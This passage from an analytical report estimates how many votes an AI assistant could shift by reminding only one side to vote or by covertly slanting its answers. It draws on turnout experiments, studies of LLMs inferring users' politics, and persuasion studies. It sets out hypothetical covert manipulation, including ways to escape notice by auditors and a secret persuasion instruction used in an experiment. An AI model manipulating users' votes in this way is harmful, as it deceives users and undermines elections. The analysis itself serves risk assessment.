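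Facebook could match only about 60% of the people Acronym wanted to reach, but those it matched saw an average of 754 ads each, far more exposure than a text or two. If the ads had no effect on the people Facebook couldn't match, the gap among those it matched was about 1.2 points.

Poor record-keeping nearly ruined the experiment. Acronym saved the list of people in the holdout group but not the full list of people assigned to see the ads. An employee happened to have kept a partial list, but it left out everyone over 55, so the results do not cover them. The *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* later corrected five errors, none of which affected the conclusions. One sentence had overstated the audience by a factor of a million, and another had given July instead of February as the month with the most persuasion spending.

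If the difference is real, slanted content can affect who votes as well as whom they vote for. An assistant that criticised one candidate to all its users might discourage some of that candidate's supporters from voting and encourage some of the rival's. Anyone who looked only at average turnout would see no change. The researchers found the difference because they had an estimate of each person's leaning and a holdout group with people on both sides.

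### Which message an AI reminder resembles

People choose to use an assistant, so its reminder is most like a text from an organisation they signed up with. But the average effect of such texts, 0.68 points, is probably too high an estimate for an assistant's reminder. *2018 November election warm sms program evaluation* (Mann, 2019) tested such texts on 1.79 million people who had used a civic organisation's online tools, for instance to register or to request a postal ballot. Turnout rose by 0.24 points in states with in-person voting, about as much as with texts from strangers. It rose by 0.75 points in the three states that mailed every voter a ballot, but that result was only marginally significant. The people in this study had also shown an interest in voting, while most users come to an assistant for something else.

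In the in-person states, Mann's most effective message offered to send recipients their polling place if they replied, and it raised turnout by 0.49 points. A message with a direct link to the same information raised turnout by 0.30 points, though the difference is only marginally significant. An assistant is well suited to this kind of exchange because it can look up the polling place, answer a question about identification and help plan the trip. It also reaches the account holder without relying on a vendor's guess at a phone number.

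The format could matter as much as the sender. Dale and Strauss argued that a reminder doesn't need a personal connection to work, as long as people notice it. In 2006 few campaigns sent texts, and people noticed them. A voting reminder from an assistant would be just as unfamiliar now, so it might be more effective than a text until other companies copied it. A notification on a phone's lock screen would probably work like a text. One card among several in a daily briefing is easier to skip and might have no more effect than an email.

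An assistant could also use the stronger methods, such as mentioning that voting records are public. But social pressure annoys some people, so a company that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason not to use it. Facebook's effect of about 0.4 percentage points was for a message that showed pictures of friends who had voted, and an assistant usually doesn't have such pictures.

An agent that helped users write to their friends could have a larger effect. Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied such an app during the 2018 midterms in *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*. The app randomly skipped some of the friends a user had lined up to message. They estimate that a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.3. This is the effect on people who got a text only because the app hadn't skipped them, so it is not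 comparable with the intent-to-treat effects above. The agent would also have to get users to send the messages. In *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024), reminders to people who had pledged to contact their friends made a negligible difference to turnout among the pledgers or their friends.

The closest test involved Resistbot, a chatbot for sending messages to members of Congress. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, found that a reminder with polling places and opening hours raised turnout among Resistbot users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Resistbot supplied the data and a small payment but had no say over publication. The odd-year election was low-salience, and Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 had found smaller but significant effects. If the effect shrank in a midterm as much as that of texts from strangers does, it would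 be about 0.7 points. Resistbot's users were also people who write to politicians, and the chatbot was far simpler than today's assistants.

No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how messages from a modern chatbot or AI agent affect recorded turnout. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in which an AI voter guide increased people's stated intention to vote in 2024. A similar experiment with a chatbot about California's ballot measures found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

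*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 4,423 participants through email addresses in state voter files, so it might be possible to look up who voted in November. But even if all the participants had been split into two equal groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a turnout effect of about 4 percentage points or more. A useful test of an assistant's reminder to vote would need so many users that the company that runs the assistant would have to conduct the test or cooperate with it.

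Until then, a reasonable estimate is that a reminder people notice raises turnout in a midterm election by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The largest experiments point to the lower half of that range, and the effect could be even smaller in a presidential year.

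## How many votes an AI assistant could move by reminding one side

A reminder that raises turnout by a few tenths of a percentage point helps one side only if more of that side's supporters get it. How many votes it adds to a candidate's lead therefore depends on the size of the turnout effect, how many voters the system can reach, and how well it can tell supporters from opponents.

Suppose the users of an assistant split evenly between two sides. Half of the registered voters it can reach then support the favoured candidate. Multiplying their number by the share who get the reminder, and then by the turnout effect, gives that candidate's extra votes. The system will also remind some opponents whom it has mistaken for supporters, and their extra votes go to the rival. Subtracting these gives:

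net gain = registered voters × reach × ½ × (share of supporters reminded − share of opponents reminded by mistake) × turnout effect

The published effects of texts and mailings are intent-to-treat effects, so they already account for people who ignore the message. The formula leaves out people who switch candidates, an effect that persuasion experiments measure.

### One state in a midterm election

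Suppose an assistant can deliver a message to 25% of a state's 5 million registered voters, and correctly guesses which of two candidates a voter supports 80% of the time. If the 1.25 million voters it reaches are evenly split, it reminds 500,000 of one candidate's supporters and, by mistake, 125,000 opponents. If the reminder works as well as a text from a stranger, which raises turnout by 0.22 percentage points, it brings out 1,100 extra supporters and 275 extra opponents. The candidate's lead grows by 825 votes, or about 0.03% of the 3 million votes cast at 60% turnout.

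The table repeats the calculation for four measured effects. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in each turnout effect.

| Reminder works as well as | Turnout effect (points) | Net gain in votes | Share of votes cast | Range in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2010 box without friends' faces | 0.00 | 0 | 0% | −2,100 to 2,100 |
| A text from a stranger | 0.22 | 825 | 0.03% | 190 to 1,460 |
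| A text from an organisation the person signed up with | 0.68 | 2,550 | 0.09% | −190 to 5,290 |
| Social-pressure mail | 1.38 | 5,175 | 0.17% | 1,160 to 9,190 |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to an assistant. The last row is closer to an upper limit, since social pressure would attract attention.

The 25% reach is an assumption. Pew found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, but those people are spread over several products. To reach a quarter of registered voters, a single company would probably have to message its occasional users too.

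The estimate also depends on the assumption that users split evenly. If 60% of users supported the favoured candidate, the same selective reminder would gain 1,100 votes. But a reminder sent to every user would gain 550, because it would reach 250,000 more supporters than opponents. Those 550 votes are two-thirds of what the selective reminder gains when users split evenly.

### When people do not vote as they lean

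The calculation so far assumes that everyone the reminder brings out votes for the side they lean towards. Suppose instead that of every 100 such people, 85 vote for that side, 10 vote for the other side and 5 leave the race blank. The net gain per 100 people is then 75 votes instead of 100, and the total gain falls from 825 votes to about 620.

The true figure could be lower. Reminders mostly affect people who vote irregularly, and these people may be less attached to a party than regular voters are. If 70 of every 100 voted as they lean and 25 voted the other way, the gain would fall to about 370 votes. Researchers can't easily check how these people voted, because the ballot is secret.

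### How well a system can guess leaning

If the system puts every user on one side or the other and is equally accurate for both, the gap between the two shares in the formula is twice the system's accuracy minus one. The gap is 60 percentage points at 80% accuracy, 30 at 65%, and zero at 50%, which is guessing. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 65% therefore halves the gain.

The best evidence on whether 80% is realistic comes from social media posts. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from what they wrote about other subjects. One group was 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party. The other was about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats.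 The researchers left out the comments from those two forums.

GPT-4o guessed the author's party from each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each user a party by majority vote among the model's most confident guesses for that user. On non-political texts, the F1 score was 0.685 for Debate.org and 0.799 for Reddit. F1 combines the share of users labelled Republican who really are Republicans with the share of actual Republicans the model found, and does the same for Democrats. Because the two parties were about equally common in these samples, random guessing would score 0.5, and the score is roughly the share of users the model got right. In the state example, a score of 0.685 would mean about 510 votes moved, and 0.799 would mean about 820.

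Accuracy depended heavily on how much people had written and on which topics. From a single non-political text, GPT-4o scored only about 0.61 or 0.62. On Debate.org, arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics, while those about sports, music, fashion and films were much less so. Some of the telling words were cultural, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Someone who uses an assistant mainly for recipes and spreadsheets may reveal very little about their politics.

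These scores are probably too high for the general public because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the people they studied were unusually willing to show their politics. But GPT-4o is two years old, and newer models may score higher.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied private chatbot conversations rather than posts written for an audience. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian users, removed messages in which users stated things such as their age, gender or religion, and had an open model, Llama 3.3, guess how each user had voted in India's 2024 general election. The F1 score was 0.52. This isn't comparable with the American scores, because Indian voters choose among more than two parties and random guessing would probably score well below 0.5. Voting preference was still the hardest trait to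 infer from the ChatGPT histories, but the histories revealed more about it than the same users' Google searches, which scored 0.46, or the YouTube videos they had watched, which scored 0.29.

People rarely tell ChatGPT their politics outright. In a larger collection of 1.24 million messages from four countries, Zaman and Garimella found personal information in about a third, and political views made up 1.5% of that third, or about one message in 190 overall. Still, at that rate, a user who has sent a thousand messages would have expressed a political view about five times, and one clear statement can be enough to show which side they favor.

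An assistant can also carry such clues from one chat to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers put remarks by invented people into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions without stating those people's politics. The answers followed the views the remarks implied. This is evidence that inferred politics can affect an answer, but it doesn't show how often the inference would be right for real users.

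A company could guess a user's party from their address as well as their conversations. In a neighbourhood that votes 70 to 30, assigning everyone to the majority party is right 70% of the time. Some states also record party registration in their voter files, which a company could match to users' names and addresses. An accuracy of 80% therefore looks achievable for users who talk about public affairs or whose records are easy to match, but optimistic for everyone else.

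The system could also send reminders only when its prediction of a user's side was fairly likely to be right. If its predictions were 90% accurate for a third of users and 55% accurate for the rest, reminding every predicted supporter in the state example would gain about 460 votes. Reminding only the predicted supporters in the first third would gain about 370, which is 80% of the votes for a third of the messages.

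### Reach, repetition and friends

Reach affects the result in direct proportion. At 10% the 825 votes become 330, and at 50% they become 1,650.

Mann and Haenschen cite experiments in which each additional contact had less effect than the one before. If each reminder added half as much as the previous one, the total gain would never exceed twice the gain from the first. Users who got a voting message every morning would also start to mention it to other people.

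The 0.22 points need no further reduction to account for campaigns texting many of the same voters, because the experiments already took place amid such messages. A reduction makes sense only where campaigns are more active than they were in those experiments, as in a state with a very close Senate race. Reminders would therefore have a smaller effect in the places where extra votes are most valuable to someone trying to tilt an election.

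Reminders could gain more votes by also bringing out recipients' friends. In Facebook's 2012 experiment, researchers estimated that for every person the message brought out directly, two more voted because a close friend had been assigned it. Suppose an assistant's reminder had the same effect and 70% of each person's close friends shared their leaning. Of every ten friends who turned out, seven would vote for the favored side and three for the other, a net gain of four. The total gain would rise from 825 votes to about 1,490. However, a reminder in a private chat would spread less easily than Facebook's banner, and the Swedish text experiment found no clear effect even on people in the same household, so leaving friends out of the main estimate is safer.

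| Change to the state example | Net gain at 0.22 points |
|---|---|
| None | 825 |
| Reach of 10% | 330 |
| Reach of 50% | 1,650 |
| Leaning guessed correctly 65% of the time | 410 |
| Leaning guessed correctly 90% of the time | 1,100 |
| 85% vote as they lean, 10% the other way, 5% skip the race | 620 |
| Friend effects as in 2012, with 70% of friends on the same side | 1,490 |

The errors multiply when several assumptions are wrong in the same direction. With a reach of 10%, an accuracy of 65% and an effect of 0.22 points, the gain is 165 votes. With a reach of 50%, an accuracy of 90% and an effect of 0.68 points, it is 6,800 votes, about 40 times as many and 0.23% of those cast. Nobody outside the companies knows enough about reach and accuracy to narrow this range much.

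### Withholding a reminder from one side

In Zittrain's scenario, Facebook shows a prompt to everybody except the users it expects to oppose its candidate. If the system classifies every user as a supporter or an opponent, this is the same as reminding only the predicted supporters, and the gain is again 825 votes.

The two methods raise turnout by different amounts when the system leaves some users unclassified. Suppose it cannot place half of them and is 80% accurate for the rest. If it reminds only guessed supporters, 40% of real supporters and 10% of real opponents get the message. If it reminds everyone except guessed opponents, the shares are 90% and 60%. The gap is 30 points either way, so both methods produce a net gain of about 410 votes. But withholding the reminder from guessed opponents brings out about 2,060 extra voters, compared with about 690 for targeting guessed supporters,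 and the company could truthfully say that it had raised turnout on both sides.

An auditor would also look for the gap in the formula, which is the difference in exposure between the two sides. In the original state example, 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents get the reminder. An auditor who knew users' leanings and had recorded what they saw could usually detect that gap with a sample of about a dozen users from each side. If the shares were 30% and 20%, the auditor would need about 300 from each side, but the company would lose most of the effect and gain only about 140 votes.

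### A local election

In a hypothetical city with 300,000 registered voters that elects its mayor on a separate date, turnout is 25%, so 75,000 people vote. With the same reach and accuracy as before, the assistant reaches 37,500 voters on each side and reminds 22,500 more supporters than opponents. Texts from strangers raise turnout in low-salience elections by 0.58 percentage points, so the net gain is about 130 votes, with a range of 83 to 178. That is 0.17% of the votes cast, about six times the share in the state example.

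The share is larger because the reminder works about 2.6 times as well and because turnout is less than half as high, so each extra vote counts 2.4 times as much. The size of the city doesn't affect the share, since the number of registered voters appears in both the gain and the total vote and cancels out.

A small contest is therefore no more exposed, in percentage terms, than the governor's race on the same general-election ballot. Four people won seats in the New Hampshire House of Representatives by one vote in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). In a district where 2,000 people vote, the reminder from the state example would add about half a vote on average, which is less than even that margin.

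Very small margins are nonetheless common in local politics. Ballotpedia's *Last year, there were 66 elections decided by 10 votes or fewer* (2024) covers the twelve months to September 2024, and its *Last year, there were 34 elections decided by 10 votes or fewer* covers the next twelve. But nonpartisan or minor-party candidates won 18 of the 34. An assistant that infers whether a user is a Democrat or a Republican may be unable to predict whom that user prefers in a nonpartisan race for the county commission, so the gap in the formula could be close to zero.

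### Comparison with real margins

Under the assumptions of the state example, the gain as a share of votes cast is one-eighth of the turnout effect. To erase a real margin, a selective reminder would therefore have needed a turnout effect eight times as large as that margin.

A fairly effective reminder to one side could have changed the outcome of the closest US House races in 2026. Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st District by 317 votes after a recount (Nir and Singer, 2026, *Morning Digest*), out of an unofficial total of about 326,000 (The Green Papers, *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*). Inquisitr's *Virginia Foxx concedes North Carolina House race to Chuck Hubbard* (2026) puts the margin in North Carolina's 5th District at 330 of 287,000 votes.

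Derek Tran won a California House race by 653 votes in 2024, according to the political newsletter Ellis Insight. *Razor-Thin Margins*, a compilation on Akashic's website, lists that year's smallest margins for the House, the Senate and the states in the presidential race. *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (Higham, 2026) reports that Colom led in Mississippi by 5,611 votes nine days after the 2026 election and that the 2008 Minnesota race ended with a 312-vote margin. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million.

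| Contest | Margin (share of votes cast) | Turnout effect needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 0.009% | 0.07 |
| Minnesota, Senate, 2008 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| California 13th District, House, 2024 | 0.09% | 0.7 |
| Minnesota 1st District, House, 2026 | 0.10% | 0.8 |
| North Carolina 5th District, House, 2026 | 0.11% | 0.9 |
| Derek Tran's California district, House, 2024 | 0.2% | 1.6 |
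| Pennsylvania, Senate, 2024 | 0.22% | 1.8 |
| Mississippi, Senate, 2026 | 0.58% | 4.7 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2024 | 0.86% | 6.9 |

If its reminders raised turnout by 0.22 points, an assistant with today's reach could have gained one side about 1,600 votes in Florida in 2000, enough to change the result. Even that is not certain, because changing the result would have required an increase of 0.07 points, and ordinary mail in presidential years has raised turnout by only 0.05 points on average.

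Changing the result of the three House races decided by about a tenth of a percent would have required raising turnout on one side by slightly more than the 0.68 points measured for texts from organisations people had signed up with. Social-pressure mail would have been enough. The two 2026 districts didn't decide who controlled the House, since Democrats won at least 260 of its 435 seats.

The same reminder could not have changed the outcome of the closest statewide races of 2024 and 2026. Kansas had several unusually close races in 2026, and its election director said he had never seen so many. The smallest margin reported in Hays Post's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) was 5,600 votes, in the race for secretary of state. Kansas has 2.037 million registered voters, so the reminder would have gained about 340 votes with an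 effect of 0.22 points and 2,100 with an effect of 1.38 points. Closing the gap would have required an effect of 3.7 points.

Otis and Williams (2026), in *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025*, a report for the electoral reform group FairVote, found that full statewide recounts shifted the margin by an average of 0.03% of the vote. The selective reminder gains almost exactly that much at 0.22 points. Recounts reversed three results in 7,437 statewide elections, but a recount could not expose a selective reminder because the people who got it cast valid votes.

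Statewide margins this small are rare. An earlier FairVote analysis, summarised in Ballotpedia's *Noteworthy recounts in the United States*, covered 5,778 statewide elections from 2000 to 2019. Sixteen of them, or about one in 360, had an original margin of 0.15% or less and went to a recount. If such margins are spread evenly between zero and 0.15%, about one election in 2,000 ends within the 0.03% that the reminder could shift. The favoured candidate would have won half of those anyway, so the reminder would change the result in about one election in 4,000. This estimate is somewhat low, because some very close races never get a full recount, and FairVote found that races for president, senator and governor go to recounts more often than others. A company would also have a better chance of changing a result if it acted in every state and election, since one reminder affects all the contests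 on a ballot.

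## Experiments on slanted answers and alerts

Because the ballot is secret, experiments on slanted answers and biased news alerts rely on people's stated opinions or voting intentions, usually collected before and after they see the slanted material. The reported shifts range from almost nothing to 87%, mostly because the experiments were designed differently.

### Search rankings and invented news

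The largest figures come from the psychologist Robert Epstein. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reported five experiments in which people researched candidates on a search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate above other pages. The preferences of undecided voters shifted by 20% or more. One experiment took place in India during a national election. According to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*, people who had not yet voted looked up Rahul Gandhi, Narendra Modi and Arvind Kejriwal, and each of three groups saw rankings that favoured a different candidate.

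These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein's measure, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of participants who say they would vote for the favoured candidate. If 1,000 undecided voters start split 500 to 500, a shift of 20% makes the split 600 to 400, a net switch of 100 people, or 10% of the group. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes the 2015 result as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which is about twice the share who switched if the groups began evenly split. The result also applies only to undecided voters. If they make up a tenth of the electorate and all of them use the biased search engine, a shift of 20% adds 2 percentage points to the favoured candidate's lead.

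The 87% comes from an experiment on alerts. In *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023) recruited 2,133 eligible US voters for four experiments on a simulated Twitter. Participants read a paragraph of about 120 words on each of two candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2019, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, and said whom they would vote for. They then scrolled through 30 made-up tweets, which on balance favoured neither man, to judge who would better protect Australia from foreign threats. In the first experiment, two of the three groups also saw five "Breaking News" alerts that seemed to come from Twitter itself. Some alerts said one candidate had been charged with drunk driving, and others said his opponent had received an honorary doctorate. All participants then voted again.

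The shift was 87% among participants who scrolled through more than half of the feed and 59% among those who scrolled less. In a group of 1,000 that starts evenly split, an 87% shift means that 435 people switch, making the final split 935 to 65.

A shift of that size is believable in this setting, but the same conditions make it a poor guide to real elections. Participants rated their familiarity with the two men at about 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed anyone who rated either man above 3. Nearly everything participants knew came from two short paragraphs, so a criminal charge easily outweighed it. In an American general election, most voters know at least which party a candidate belongs to. The charges were also invented, and a platform that falsely told half a state that a Senate candidate had been arrested would quickly face legal action from him.

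In the fourth experiment, people saw a single alert. Among those who scrolled through more than half of the feed, a negative alert produced a 51% shift and a positive one 16%, so most of the 87% probably came from the scandals. An assistant that only praised its preferred candidate would produce a much smaller shift.

Epstein and his colleagues stress that only 2.1% of the people who saw the alerts in the first experiment expressed any concern about bias. But the researchers had asked whether anything in the feed "bothered" them, and a third did mention the damaging news. Someone who reads that a politician has been arrested has little reason to suspect whoever sent the alert. Noticing bias may not protect people from it, either. According to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, 8.6% of the participants in one of the 2015 search experiments recognised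 the bias, and on average they shifted further than the rest. Another possible explanation is that those who read most closely both noticed the slant and absorbed more of it.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not real voters in a real election, where other influences could override the alerts. The experiments show how alerts can affect people who know almost nothing about the candidates. Because the researchers assigned the alerts at random, the experiments did not test how well a platform could target people by their political leaning.

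*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested answer boxes, which come closer to what an AI assistant does. Biased search results alone produced a shift of 44%. Adding a slanted answer above them raised it to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the box clicked on fewer results, 3.4 on average instead of 4.3, so they had fewer chances to come across another view.

### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

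Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, review an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it promoted rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The chatbots were better at winning over the candidate's opponents than at mobilising existing supporters. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs found shifts of at least 10 points.

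A shift of a few points on this scale is likely to change votes only among people near the middle. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted, whereas a company that wanted to tilt an election would not tell its users.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying facts and evidence, not all of it accurate. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A fact-checker who goes through a slanted answer line by line may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

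Experiments on policy issues have found larger effects. Vargiu and Nai also describe a study in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss 707 political issues with chatbots. The researchers estimated that a chatbot optimised for persuasion in every way they had tested could move opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. The same settings also made the chatbot less accurate.

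*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

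The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A company trying to influence users covertly would have difficulty using this approach, because users would likely notice dozens of political claims in answers to unrelated questions.

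In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven AI models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models had the largest effect and Grok the smallest.

Much of the effect fades. In the experiment on Harris and Trump, about a third of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Slanted answers would therefore matter most in the last weeks before people vote.

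*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that chatbots reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that chatbots could strengthen those views. If this holds in elections, an assistant could more easily weaken the views of a rival's supporters than strengthen those of its favored candidate's supporters.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

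A political message works only if people receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. Experiments that pay people to have a political conversation guarantee that they receive the message, but in ordinary use many people never bring up politics.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own assistant, with web search, voice input and a daily digest. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

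In the covert group of 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

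The researchers treated a survey question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot measure. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero), while one open conversation moved it 21 points (95% interval 17 to 25). On a three-question index, which picks up smaller changes in opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and was barely statistically significant. The open conversation's effect was 0.36, about ten times as large.

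One reason for the gap is that the argument seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap between their effect and that of the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never saw the argument roughly doubles the covert effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A typical covert argument was also shorter, at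 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The covert effect may also fade quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. The comparison is only suggestive because these groups depend on what people chose to talk about.

Even at this low dose, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A cruder attempt would be far more obvious. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

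A determined company might shift users' views more than this experiment did. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild, did not train the models to be more persuasive, and told participants that they might encounter persuasive material. But they also chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and which comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. Candidates come up less often. The researchers counted 1,501 conversations about the midterms among the 202,521 on the platform in those eight weeks, or about one for every two participants. But the count stops in early autumn, and interest in an election usually grows as it approaches.

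### Slant that nobody asked for

An assistant can also shift people's opinions without being told to persuade them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events: the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version and others read one written by GPT-4o, whose summaries were all accurate. They then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

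On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), Wikipedia readers' opinions averaged 3.47, and those of people who read GPT-4o's ordinary summary averaged 3.57. When the researchers had GPT-4o write from a liberal point of view, the average was 3.67, and from a conservative one it was 3.36. The ordinary summary therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. These results show that the choice between two accurate texts can shift opinion a little. They do not prove that GPT-4o's version was the slanted one, because Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline either.

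The summaries with a deliberate liberal slant moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount, while those with a deliberate conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives. This difference may have more to do with how GPT-4o writes than with the readers.

In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, called the effects modest but said they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The eight-week experiment on basic income doesn't support this, since its weekly surveys found no detectable effect in any of seven weeks and no clear growth over time. But one brief argument every few weeks is a weak test of what happens to someone who gets most of their facts from a slanted source.

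*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports more reassuring results from randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants judged true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and judged the claims again. Both groups became better informed by almost the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be persuasive. But testing knowledge reveals little about slant, because a selection of true facts about a candidate can still mislead a voter. In the institute's survey around the 2024 British general election, 13% of eligible voters said they had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice.

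### Why real campaigns persuade so few voters

Field experiments in real campaigns have found much smaller effects than most of these studies. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections* (2018), which draws on 49 field experiments. In a general election, most voters can use party labels to decide, and they hear from both sides for months. Kalla also worked on the eight-week experiment, whose paper cites this work as a reason to expect covert persuasion to be even weaker in a prominent election than on basic income.

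The obvious reply is that an assistant differs from a door-to-door canvasser because people trust it, talk to it every day, and do so in private, where no rival can answer what it tells them. Epstein stresses the last point. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, one of his later papers, argues that opponents can respond to an advertisement but cannot counteract a bias in a platform's own algorithm.

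The evidence for this reply is thin so far. In the eight-week experiment, users' trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month. The covert effect looked larger among those who trusted the assistant, 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect also didn't build up with daily use. The assistant had almost no competition on basic income, since elected officials rarely talk about it, yet the effect was small. In a Senate race, the assistant's users would still see the other candidate's advertisements, even if those advertisements didn't respond to what the assistant had told users.

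The reply is stronger for races without advertising. A voter who asks an assistant about two candidates for county judge may hear nothing else about them, which would leave the voter in much the same position as Epstein's participants judging Morrison and Shorten. No field experiment described here covers such a race.

### A rough estimate for one state

These results allow a rough estimate for the state in the reminder example, where the assistant reaches 1.25 million registered voters and correctly guesses which way 80% of them lean. Suppose it slants its answers only for people it takes to be the rival's supporters. It would then slant answers for 500,000 of the rival's 625,000 supporters, of whom 300,000 would vote at 60% turnout.

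If covert argument changes the votes of 1% of them, as it did with the imaginary ballot measure, 3,000 people switch. Each switch changes the lead by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, while an extra supporter at the polls changes it by only one. The lead therefore grows by 6,000 votes, or 0.2% of the 3 million cast.

This estimate assumes that an assistant can shift votes for a senator as much as opinions about basic income, which probably overstates the effect. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, support for Harris or Trump moved by 2 to 3 points, while support for the Massachusetts ballot measure moved by 10 or more. If votes for candidates move a quarter as much as opinions on policy, the gain falls to 1,500 votes. Given the interval from the eight-week experiment, the result could range from a loss of 2,400 votes to a gain of about 5,600. The central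 figure is nearly twice the 825 votes that the same assistant would gain by reminding one side to vote, but it is much less certain.

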